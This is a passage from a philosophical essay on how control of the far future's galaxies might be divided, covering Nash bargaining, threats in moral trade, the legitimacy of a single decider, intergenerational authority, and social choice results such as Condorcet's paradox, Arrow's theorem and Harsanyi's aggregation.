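Tomasik describes deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means eliminating most habitats. If each side values winning a fight for control at 100 and losing at 0, and their chances are equal, each can expect 50. But the ecologists care most about variety and large animals, so the welfarists could concentrate on insects that the ecologists would hardly miss. This compromise might be worth about 60 to each side. However, bargaining produces a fair result only if the parties start in a fair position.

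To find an exact split, Tomasik uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default. Suppose that when the welfarists get *a*, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − *a*²/100. With equal strength, the solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, the defaults are 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists, and the product to maximise is

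(*a* − 20) × (100 − *a*²/100 − 80)

The welfarists now get about a third of what they want and the ecologists nearly nine-tenths. The animals suffer just as much in both, but their defenders are weaker in the second case. Tomasik doesn't like this, but sees no way to avoid it.

The decider may be able to set a default for the talks, since for a year she controls what happens if they fail. If nobody gets a galaxy until everyone agrees, people who would be content with empty galaxies can demand almost anything in return for agreeing. If everyone receives an equal claim beforehand, a group's bargaining power depends on its size. And if the default is a randomly chosen dictator, the few people who want to create a hell can take everything, as Cederborg showed.

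She also has to choose when the bargaining happens. A growing movement might do better to wait until it is stronger, though waiting is risky. Tomasik gives the example of Groupon, an online business that refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. One reason to bargain early is that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so, according to Forethought, people might accept a procedure now that they would reject once they knew.

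Distance is another reason to divide the future. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, would take 55 million years to reach its centre. The owners of a distant galaxy could also destroy any inspectors sent to check whether they were keeping their promises. Tomasik thinks space would be easiest to divide before the first spacecraft leave, but he doubts that anyone could keep their goals unchanged for billions of years afterwards.

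People who bargain over the future before they are rich may sell their claim to a galaxy for a comfortable house. The decider could avoid this by handing out claims early and banning their sale until everyone is well off.

### Threats

A man who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat so that vegetarians would pay him to stop. Ord worries that such incentives could erode much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts they would make it harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay. Threats are harder to escape. In the Forethought essay, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob must either risk the animals suffering or have less to spend on what he values. Either way, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without Alice.

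A society of bargainers can therefore do worse than its members hoped. The most scrupulous people may lose the most, because others can threaten them and they won't make threats in return. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

A few threats that people do carry out could matter even more. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes into making things as bad as possible and the other 99 per cent into making them as good as possible. If the worst use of a galaxy is *w* times as bad as the best use is good, the future's value is

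0.99 − 0.01 × *w*

Forethought gives two examples. When *w* is 1, the result is 0.98, so the threats reduce it by only two percentage points. When *w* is 100, the result is −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe.

Threats do the most damage to people who think suffering matters much more than happiness, and to people who weigh the two equally but believe that terrible things take far fewer resources to create than wonderful ones. Anyone who counts good and bad separately, and puts a limit on how much good can count but not on how much bad can, is also vulnerable. Once she reaches that limit, no further good can make up for another executed threat. Threats do the least damage to someone with bounded values who adds good and bad into one total and weighs them about equally.

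MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied threats closely, and there is little public writing on the subject, partly because discussing threats might encourage them. So nobody knows whether 1 per cent is too high or too low. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't rule out every threat of this kind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect an objective line would be very hard to draw. They would still try hard to prevent such threats, even if that required large sacrifices.

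### What the decider would have to protect

The decider can adopt this position without predicting that most people will agree with her or with one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires only that a minority would reach the right view and devote most of their resources to it. They would accept a minority as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

A minority that small could easily end up with no power at all. If the decider gave the galaxies to a thousand people picked at random, the chance of including anyone from the minority would be about 0.1 per cent. A vote of all humanity would include all 8,000 members, but the majority could ban whatever the minority valued most. Forethought compares this to the bans in most rich countries on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value highly but a minority does. A hedonist might think these drugs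 are among the best things anyone can buy.

So the decider would give people claims that no majority could cancel, let them trade, and prevent threats as well as she could. She might also reserve something for groups that are easy to satisfy. Ten galaxies might give ten such groups almost everything they want, and if her values were linear, she would lose only 1 per cent of her thousand. If she later found that she agreed with one of those groups, she would be very glad she had reserved those galaxies.

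### Values that should get nothing

Giving slaveholders a tenth of the galaxies to fill with slaves would be monstrous, even if they held a tenth of the world's power. Moral trade doesn't protect against this, because it guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make the deal, and the slaves wouldn't be among them.

Some writers doubt that compromise can settle such conflicts. The philosopher Räikkä quotes several, including Joseph Carens, who distinguished conflicts of principle from conflicts of interest and thought it "not obvious" that compromise could settle a conflict of principle. Tomasik is more hopeful. People often become less willing to give up something sacred when offered money for it, but they seem more willing to exchange it for something else they hold sacred. That may show that deals over principles are possible, but it doesn't show that making one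 with a slaveholder would be right.

Tomasik considers the case of Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Opponents of slavery are now so much stronger that they could get a compromise more than 99 per cent against it, or offer Joe a couple of extra shirts to listen to their arguments. Yet even 1 per cent of the decider's thousand galaxies would be ten galaxies with slavery. The compromise is also so one-sided only because slavery has already lost. Two or three centuries ago, a bargain weighted by power might have given slaveholders a great many galaxies.

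A better defence of compromise is that people who get nothing may fight. Suppose a cruel group would accept ten galaxies and fill them with suffering worth −2 per galaxy, or −20 in total. If it gets nothing, it has a 5 per cent chance of seizing all thousand, and the expected value of that is

0.05 × 1,000 × (−2) = −100

On these figures, giving the group ten galaxies is the lesser evil. Offering it twenty on condition that it creates no victims would be better still, if it would accept. But if cruel groups get extra galaxies, more people will claim to be cruel.

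The decider doesn't need to make concessions to anyone, because nobody can fight her during her year. She could give slaveholders the same claims as everyone else and forbid all owners to create victims. That rule is easier to justify than a ban on drugs that the majority merely doesn't value, because it protects someone who never agreed to the arrangement. But it would be hard to apply to digital minds, because people who disagree about whether a mind can suffer will disagree about whether it is a victim. A majority could also define the word to include anything it disliked. Whoever settles such cases for everyone will have great power over what the other owners may do.

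## The case that no one has the right to decide alone

Every plan so far, including the one to divide the galaxies among rival groups, begins with the decider choosing it for everyone. Several political philosophers would say she has no right to do this, however good her choice is.

A right to decide could mean authority or legitimacy, which Enoch distinguishes in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. A state has *authority* if its commands can create duties. It is *legitimate* if the process that produced those commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. For one year the decider has the power to make everyone comply. She would also have authority only if her plan gave the rancher a duty to stay out of a galaxy he wanted, and legitimacy only if it were permissible for her machines to stop him.

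### Knowing best

Knowing best what to do does not settle who should be in charge. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) calls the mistake of letting expertise take the place of consent the *expert/boss fallacy*, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We don't put medical decisions to a vote, because a few people know far more about medicine than the rest. But Estlund points out that a doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never given that kind of consent to their government.

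Suppose one religion is true and has consequences for politics. If knowledge gave people authority, its believers could rule everyone who sincerely doubted it. Estlund thinks that such doubts block the step from expertise to authority, but that not every doubt does. He requires a justification for power to be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, but he disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others.

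The decider might reflect for a century and find the best possible plan, but the monk can't check that she has. He knows only that she controls the galaxies and claims to have thought hard about them. His doubts are reasonable even if she is right, and Estlund thinks reasonable doubts are enough to deny her authority.

In a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund used the same argument against giving economists extra votes. He claimed only that reasonable citizens could think economists untrustworthy. The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability*, that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund had already granted, in *On Bosses*, that majorities boss people too. Elsewhere he describes democracy as a symmetrical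 kind of subjection, in which each person is subject to the citizens as a whole. The decider's plan lacks that symmetry, because eight billion people would be subject to her while she would be subject to nobody.

Estlund thinks people want more than fairness from a procedure. Drawing a plan for the galaxies out of a hat would be fair, since everyone would equally have no influence on the result. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer mustn't free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the verdict was wrong. The verdict binds him even if it is mistaken, partly because trials have some tendency to get things right. Democratic decisions bind people in a similar way, even if more accurate procedures exist, provided that democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view.

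If the decider holds a careful vote and dislikes the result, she is in the jailer's position. But Estlund accepts that democracy would lose the accuracy on which its authority depends if most voters were selfish and uninformed. If people spent only one evening thinking about what to do with the galaxies, and chose no better than a lottery would, the result might not bind anyone. The decider's own plan wouldn't bind anyone either, so she would have to look for a better procedure.

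Estlund believes that when people would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, they are as bound by it as if they had agreed. The decider might argue that people are bound by her plan in this way, because it would be wrong to refuse one so good. But Estlund's example is a jury system, whose tendency to reach correct verdicts is apparent to all qualified points of view, and nothing comparable is apparent about the decider. He also applies the idea only to authority, not to the use of force.

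His argument may still leave room for some rule by the well-informed, as the critique *Estlund on Epistocracy* maintains. For instance, the decider could pick a thousand people by lot and pay them to study the galaxies for the rest of the year. They would then know more than everybody else, without anyone having to agree beforehand on who the experts were.

### Treating people as equals

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano, mentioned above) starts from equality instead of knowledge in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He thinks justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this involves, so a society also has to treat them as equals in a way that each of them can see. He calls this *public equality*, which Lefkowitz (2009), in *Review of The Constitution of Equality*, sums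 up as justice that people can see being done. A society achieves it by giving everyone an equal say in collective decisions, liberal rights and an economic minimum.

Even if the decider's plan gives everyone's interests equal weight, the rancher can't see that it does. He can see, though, that her judgement counted and his didn't. Thomas Christiano argues that someone without a say loses a chance to correct for other people's biases, to feel at home in the world and to have others affirm him as an equal. A perfect plan wouldn't make up for all of this. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that people who disobey a decision in which everyone had an equal say fail to respect their equality. If he is right, the decider would wrong the voters by holding the vote and then ignoring it.

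Thomas Christiano thinks equal votes particularly suit people with equal stakes. His clearest case is a *common world*, in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Many modern states come close, because so much in them depends on shared laws, courts and schools. The galaxies fit this description less well, because a voter who will never leave Earth has little at stake in them compared with somebody who will be born there, and the owners of distant galaxies may hardly affect one another. Where people's interests are less closely connected, Christiano recommends fair negotiation between societies.

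Equal votes can also leave some people with no influence. The 40 per cent who want settlement would lose every vote to the wilderness majority, even if humanity voted on the galaxies one at a time. Thomas Christiano calls such a group a *persistent minority*, and thinks its existence undercuts the majority's authority. He proposes partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. Here, partial autonomy could mean giving the settlers some of the galaxies. Public equality may therefore favour the same division that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for, though for a different reason.

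### Judging power by its results

Arneson (2009) opens *Democracy is not intrinsically just* with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character declares that things belong to people who are good for them. He thinks about political power in much the same way. As Arneson (2019) explains in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, an *instrumentalist* holds that a society should have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. The systems only have to be compared with one another, so an undemocratic regime with miserable results would still be the right choice if every alternative were even slightly worse.

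Arneson's best example against democracy's defenders resembles Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century. A stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics in many ways, though every Catholic can still vote, speak freely and organise. Thomas Christiano can reply that these Catholics are a persistent minority, so the majority has lost its authority. But then anyone defending the majority's right to rule has to look at how the majority uses its power, as Arneson recommends.

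If the decider's plan is worth 50 units and a vote is worth 10, instrumentalism seems to imply that she should go ahead. But Arneson's standard is impartial morality, so even on this view she needs to show that her plan is better by a standard that isn't merely her own.

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anybody could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His main answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that one person has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by following her own judgement. The decider might therefore have authority over the rancher, who would choose badly, but not over the economist, who knows as much as the decider.

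*The Service Conception* pairs the thesis with Raz's *independence condition*, under which authority is legitimate only where it matters more that people act on the right reasons than that they decide for themselves. A matchmaker might find you a better husband than you would, but you may still have good reason to choose your own. Soares, who wants humanity to shape its own future, could say that humanity likewise has good reason to decide for itself what happens to the galaxies. So the decider can't use Raz's theory to avoid the dispute about whether humanity is entitled to choose.

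Critics doubt that good guidance is enough to give someone authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz gives reasons of the wrong kind for authority. If your neighbour always picks better investments than you do, you would be wise to copy her, but you don't wrong her by choosing your own. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz can't explain why democratic decisions are more likely to be sound. Someone who accepts Raz's theory could conclude that many democratic decisions have less authority than people think.

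### Jefferson and Madison

A plan for the galaxies would bind people long after the voters were dead. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take what it produces, and Jefferson held that this right ends at death.

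Jefferson used a French table of deaths to work out how long a law should last. He calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, or roughly 19 years. After that, the majority that made the law no longer exists. He concluded that public debts, laws and constitutions all expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". For example, if earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the income from French land, Jefferson denied that the living French would have to surrender their country to the lenders.

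Jefferson argued that a new generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is no substitute for having those laws expire, because representation is unequal, factions capture councils and bribery corrupts them. According to Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, the idea that the earth belongs to the living was already a cliché, but Jefferson held on to it. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he wrote that a new majority may change anything except people's inherent and unalienable rights.

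In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that Jefferson's doctrine was a great one but didn't fit human affairs. He argued that a constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government at all. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over what came next. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. The living, he added, have title only to the earth in its natural state. If they enjoy improvements the dead made, they owe something in return, as long as the debt doesn't exceed the benefit.

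Madison's deepest objection was that Jefferson's principle would undermine majority rule. He argued that no law of nature lets a majority bind a minority. People have to agree to that rule, and nobody asks each new adult to agree. He therefore thought people could assent tacitly to established laws by not objecting to them.

Jefferson would reject a permanent plan for the galaxies, and Madison's reply offers the decider only limited support. Madison argued that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit. The descendants of settlers who made a lifeless world habitable may therefore owe them something, but nobody has improved an untouched galaxy, so by the same principle each generation has a fresh title to it. Tacit assent doesn't support the plan either if machines carry it out whatever people think, because silence is evidence of agreement only when an objection might achieve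 something. Madison's practical worries still apply, since settlers may not build much on worlds they expect to lose in 19 years.

### People who don't exist yet

Many people find it plausible that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. By that standard, a vote of everyone alive is hardly more democratic than one person's decree. If eight trillion people will eventually live across the galaxies, today's eight billion voters are about 0.1 per cent of those affected, and most of them are among those with the least at stake.

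The other 99.9 per cent can't vote, and who they are depends on the result. Each plan would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough generations two plans would lead to entirely different people. Philosophers call the resulting puzzles the *non-identity problem*. Suppose plan A would produce ten trillion people who love crowded cities, and plan B one trillion who love empty forests. Each group would probably vote for the plan that created it. If everyone who might exist gets a vote, plan A wins because it would create more voters. If only people who will exist get a vote, nobody knows who the voters are until the decider has chosen a plan.

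*Why I am probably not a longtermist*, which aims to respect other people's values after reflection, proposes counting groups instead of individuals, partly to avoid rewarding groups that outbreed the rest. This would reduce the advantage of a large population, but someone would still have to decide which possible groups count. A planner could also create minds that wanted above all to live under her plan, and their approval would show only that she had succeeded in designing them that way.

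So the principle can't work as a rule for an election, but it can still require the decider to leave future people as much control over their own lives as she can. Suppose a plan brings a man into existence as a slave. He can't complain that the plan made him worse off, since he wouldn't have existed without it, but he can complain that nobody had a right to own him. Estlund's and Thomas Christiano's objections to rule by one person similarly concern who has power over whom, so they don't depend on showing that anybody would have been better off under another plan.

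### Gardeners and architects

The essay *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* argues that people who would design the far future risk "cosmic-scale paternalism". For example, our descendants might think the best life is one spent in a digital pod with an artificial lover. We might be horrified, but the essay questions whether we have the right to prevent it. It proposes that we act like gardeners, who tend the soil without knowing what will bloom, rather than architects, who fix the structure.

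The decider shapes the future even if she refuses to choose. If she gives up control on the first day, whoever launches first may take the galaxies. If she bans launches, the people who would have been born there will never exist. Even if she only tends what others start, she has to decide what to stop.

This is a good answer to the complaint that she would shape the lives of people who never agreed to it, because every option does that. It doesn't justify controlling more than she has to, though. Parents can't avoid choosing their daughter's first language, but that doesn't entitle them to choose her husband when she is thirty.

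The word "paternalism" also covers less than the essay suggests. It usually means overriding someone's choices for their own good. That describes machines that drag contented people out of their pods, but not machines that stop people from forcing others into pods, because those protect one person from another. If the decider arranged for the galaxies to contain only people who would never want a pod, she would override nobody's choice. She would still have far more control over them than the machines would, so someone who fears her power should worry about more than paternalism.

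### What legitimacy is worth

Suppose again that the decider's plan is worth 50 units and a vote is worth 10, this time by a standard that everyone should accept. If legitimacy is an absolute limit, she may try to persuade the voters but may not overrule them, even to gain the extra 40 units.

She might instead treat the lack of legitimacy as a cost of *L* units. She should then decide alone only if

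50 − *L* > 10

which means that *L* must be below 40. It is hard to see how anyone would choose a figure for *L*, and a fixed figure leads to odd results. If the galaxies were a thousand times as valuable, the gap would be 40,000 units, and a cost of 100 would hardly matter. Yet overruling eight billion people doesn't seem a smaller wrong because they were voting on something more important. Anyone who agrees has to let the cost grow with the stakes or go back to an absolute limit.

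Legitimacy can matter to an instrumentalist too, as evidence about how well someone is likely to choose. Suppose a hundred people might find themselves in the decider's position, and all of them believe they would do better than a vote. Twenty would achieve 50 units, and the other eighty would achieve −10. On average, they would achieve

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−10) = 2

The vote's 10 units are better, so none of them has a good enough reason to overrule it just because she is convinced she would do better than the vote. A reliable forecast that she was one of the twenty would remove this reason for restraint, but it would not remove an absolute limit.

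### When humanity would choose an atrocity

Suppose the vote would fill a hundred galaxies with slaves and leave nine hundred wild. Thomas Christiano thinks a majority has no authority to create the slaves. In his view, a majority has authority because majority rule treats people as equals, and it loses that authority when its decision clearly denies someone's equality. His critic Corey Brettschneider argued that even such a decision keeps some weight, which other considerations may outweigh. Christiano replied with an example of a small injustice, in which a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If majority decisions always carried weight, one person's lost votes could hardly outweigh the will of a whole legislature, yet overturning the decision seems right.

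If a majority loses its authority, the decider doesn't thereby gain it. Thomas Christiano thinks majorities keep their authority even when they commit major injustices, unless those injustices publicly deny people's equality. A low value share is a much weaker complaint than that. He would let a court strike down laws that violate public equality, but only if it reliably strikes down those laws and leaves the others alone. He also doubts that anyone can protect minorities by giving power to an even smaller minority, and he cites evidence that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do. On this model, the decider could strike out the hundred slave galaxies, much as Yudkowsky's Last Judge could stop a result without rewriting it, but she couldn't also fill the other nine hundred with cities just because she thought wilderness was a waste.

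That seems better than an absolute duty to obey the vote, and safer than letting the decider replace any result she thinks inferior. But she must recognise an atrocity correctly, and she may be tempted to call too many things atrocities.

The voters might also agree unanimously to fill a hundred galaxies with factory farms. But pigs can't object or see whether anyone counts them as equals, so humans who vote to farm them are ruling over beings who will never have a say, not governing themselves. The decider would rule over the voters in much the same way. Giving the animals votes wouldn't solve this, because people would have to cast those votes. With billions of animals to represent, whoever appointed their trustees could decide the election.

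Whether the decider may forbid the farms depends partly on what Estlund would count as a qualified view. Many people believe that animals matter very little. If their view is qualified, her certainty that they are wrong gives her no more authority over them than the pope's certainty gives him over atheists. If it is more like a belief in racial supremacy, their objections don't count. Popular opinion can't settle which it is, since belief in racial supremacy was once popular too. The question is easier for an instrumentalist who thinks animal suffering matters, because the suffering counts among the results whatever the voters believe. The decider could at least make the voters wait, since they could still build the farms later, but no later vote could help the animals that had already lived in them.

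## Whether humanity has values or makes choices as a whole

If the decider has no right to choose alone, the obvious alternative is to let humanity choose. But eight billion people want different things, and it isn't clear that humanity as a whole wants anything or has ever decided anything.

### Humanity as a teenager

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes about humanity much as he might write about a person. He says that it lacks maturity and foresight, and that whether it survives this era is "a choice humanity will make". The long reflection is part of what he calls a grand strategy for humanity. In a 2019 talk, Ord said that by risking its entire future, humanity shows a serious lack of patience, prudence and wisdom.

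In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) compares our species to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. Like a teenager, humanity is quickly becoming stronger and better able to get into trouble, but it has no guardian to steer it away from dangers it doesn't understand.

Ord uses the comparison to ask what people could achieve if they acted together and what responsibilities they share. It also helps him find faults that no individual has. Sandberg (2025) points out in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* that nobody wants climate change or could cause it alone. In a passage Sandberg quotes, Ord leaves open whether humanity's virtues and vices matter morally in themselves or are just a useful way to diagnose weaknesses.

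He also admits that the comparison has limits, since humanity "is not a coherent agent" and people disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he says this is true of every group, and we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

That is a fair defence of the way he talks, but humanity has no equivalent of a company's board, which can sign contracts in the company's name. Sandberg thinks a civilisation could have virtues of its own, but doubts that humanity controls its actions well enough yet to be an autonomous agent. States sometimes act together, as they did to protect the ozone layer under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but no institution has authority over all of them.

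Treating humanity as a single person does little harm in discussions of extinction, because almost everyone wants to avoid it and almost any way of consulting them would give the same answer. Doing so is much riskier when deciding what to do with the galaxies, since people want different things for them.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose humanity consists of three equal blocs and has three options: settle space widely, stay near Earth for good, or wait a thousand years before deciding.

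- *Expansionists* would most like to settle. They would rather stay than wait, because they fear the world government that would have to enforce the delay.
- *Homebodies* would most like to stay. They would rather wait than settle, because waiting at least keeps the galaxies wild for a thousand years.
- *Deliberators* would most like to wait. They would rather settle than stay, because they can't bear to give up the galaxies for good.

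Suppose each person ranks three options consistently, but two thirds of people prefer settling to staying, two thirds prefer staying to waiting, and two thirds prefer waiting to settling. Whichever option humanity chooses, two thirds of people would prefer one of the others. This is *Condorcet's paradox*, named after an eighteenth-century French philosopher.

The decider could break the circle by holding a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the option she had held back. The option she held back would always win. If people first vote on settling and staying, settling wins and then loses to waiting. If they first vote on staying and waiting, staying wins and then loses to settling. She could therefore get any result she wanted by choosing which option to hold back, even if everyone voted honestly and the votes were counted honestly.

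The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids cycles when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences in Condorcet's paradox can't fit this pattern. With three options, the middle one would be nobody's last choice, but here each option is some bloc's last choice. If the expansionists came to prefer waiting to staying, waiting would become the middle option and would beat each of the others by two to one.

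### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some defect of this kind. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a single ranking for the group, and asked for five things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* and an earlier edition of the entry set out:

- The rule works whatever coherent rankings people have.
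- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's strict preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no rule does all five. Majority voting on pairs of options can produce a cycle. A points system always produces a ranking, but it lets a hopeless option affect the contest between the others. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank settling first, staying second and waiting third, while 40 per cent rank staying first, waiting second and settling third. Each ballot gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. For every hundred voters, the totals are

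- settling: 60 × 2 = 120
- staying: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- waiting: 40 × 1 = 40

Staying wins if waiting is on the ballot, but if the decider removes waiting, settling beats staying by 60 to 40. So even though waiting is nobody's favourite, whoever decides whether to list it also decides what happens to the galaxies.

The decider could satisfy the other four conditions by ignoring everyone else and using her own ranking. This shows why one person's values can seem much tidier than humanity's, but it isn't a reason to let her ignore everyone else.

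Arrow's theorem means that someone has to decide which of its conditions to give up, and people who disagree about how to use the galaxies may disagree about that too. The theorem doesn't show that voting is pointless or that people can't choose together.

### How a group can make up its mind

Groups can also struggle to form consistent opinions. Suppose the economist, the monk and the rancher each speak for a third of humanity. They agree that people should settle the galaxies only if the settlers would be happy and if creating happy people makes the world better.

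| | The settlers would be happy | Creating happy people makes the world better | People should settle the galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monk | Yes | No | No |
| Rancher | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Humanity would settle the galaxies if it voted on the premises and accepted what follows, but not if it voted only on the conclusion.

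List and Pettit proved a result much like Arrow's. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, gives everyone equal influence and decides every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question. No such rule can guarantee that the group's opinions will be complete and consistent when the questions are connected in this way.

*Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group can be an agent. On this account, an agent has a picture of the world and aims, and acts on both reasonably consistently. A group can do this if its members organise themselves to keep its opinions consistent. They might vote on premises and accept whatever follows, or hold a trial vote on every question and revise the results if they conflict. Group agency therefore requires nothing beyond the members and the way they organise themselves.

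The drawback is that the majority can't have its way on every question. If humanity settles the galaxies because it has accepted the premises, it acts on a conclusion that two thirds of people reject. Someone who thinks the choice belongs to everyone might find this hard to accept. But if the majority decides each question separately, the group may be unable to explain its decisions or stick to a plan.

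By this standard, humanity isn't much of an agent today. No common process connects what its parliaments, markets and treaties do, so nobody has to reconcile them when they conflict. People could build such a process, but Ord counts everyone who has ever lived or will live as part of humanity, and most of them would be left out because the dead can't revise their opinions and the unborn can't vote. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord suggests giving future generations ombudspersons, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. They could speak for the unborn on questions like climate change, where Ord thinks we have a very good idea of what later people would want. On what to do with the galaxies, they would mostly be offering their own guesses.

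### Adding up what people want

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. If the decider also knew how strongly people felt, she could break the cycle. The table gives invented values for the three equal blocs.

| | Settle | Stay | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionists | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Homebodies | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Deliberators | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 190 |

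Waiting wins easily, because the homebodies like it almost as much as staying.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a striking argument for adding values up in this way. Suppose each person chooses consistently among gambles, so that we can describe them as maximising their expected utility. Suppose the group does so too, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

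U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is the weight that person gets. The formula leaves out a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the expansionists get three times the weight of everyone else, settling scores 320, waiting 190 and staying 130, so settling wins. To say that everyone counts equally, the decider needs some way to compare one person's gain with another's. People's choices among gambles don't provide one, because they don't fix the size of the units. Multiplying all the expansionists' numbers by three would describe their choices just as well.

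The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), by the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, examines what happens when they don't. Mongin required the group to have consistent probabilities and values and never to go against a preference that all its members share. If the members differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, the group can meet these requirements only by copying one member. Under a stricter version of the unanimity requirement, it can't meet them at all.

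The trouble is that people can agree on an act for incompatible reasons. Suppose the economist and the monk each speak for half of humanity, and they are deciding whether to send machines to a distant galaxy. The machines will either build cities there or guard it as wilderness. The economist wants cities and is 90 per cent sure that the machines will build them. The monk wants wilderness and is 90 per cent sure that they will guard it. Compared with leaving the galaxy alone, each values the outcome they want at 100 and the other at −100, and the launch costs each of them 10. Each therefore expects to gain

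0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) − 10 = 70

Both vote for the launch. But whatever the machines do, one voter will gain 90 and the other will lose 110. With equal weights, their values add up to −20 for certain, so the group should refuse something that both members want. Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

A unanimous vote for a plan is therefore weaker evidence of shared values than it looks. People who disagree may also have the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in their Forethought essay that two people may take opposite sides on legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. The decider would learn more by asking people what they want and, separately, what they expect to happen.

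She could also ignore unanimous votes when people's reasons conflict. This seems sensible if she only wants to predict what will serve people best. But if the choice belongs to the economist and the monk, she may have to tell each what the other believes and then let them launch anyway.

### Wants and judgements

A vote can count what people want for themselves or what they think is right. Suppose a hundred people must decide whether settlers may farm animals. Seventy want to eat the meat and sixty think the farms would be wrong, so at least thirty do both. A procedure for satisfying wants would allow the farms, unless it also counted what the animals want, but one for pooling moral judgements would forbid them.

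Both procedures may use the same ballot, so it matters whether the question asks what people want or what they judge to be right. The procedures also treat minorities differently. If people are reporting wants, the thirty who don't want meat might deserve some compensation. If they are reporting judgements, the forty who see nothing wrong with the farms may be mistaken, and compensating them would be as odd as compensating jurors who were outvoted.

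Pooling judgements works well only if people are fairly reliable. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority's chance falls to about 2 per cent. Both results illustrate Condorcet's *jury theorem*. People also learn their morals from one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The approval of slavery by thousands of ancient Greeks was therefore much weaker evidence than thousands of independent judgements would have been.

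Moral antirealists can make the same distinction. For instance, asking people to estimate what they would all value after reflection is different from asking what each of them wants now.

Ord hopes that the long reflection will lead humanity to the true answer about which future is best, if moral questions have true answers, according to passages of *The Precipice* quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022). Failing that, he wants the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even that is impossible, he wants the best compromise between the remaining views, and in a note he discusses dividing the galaxies among them.

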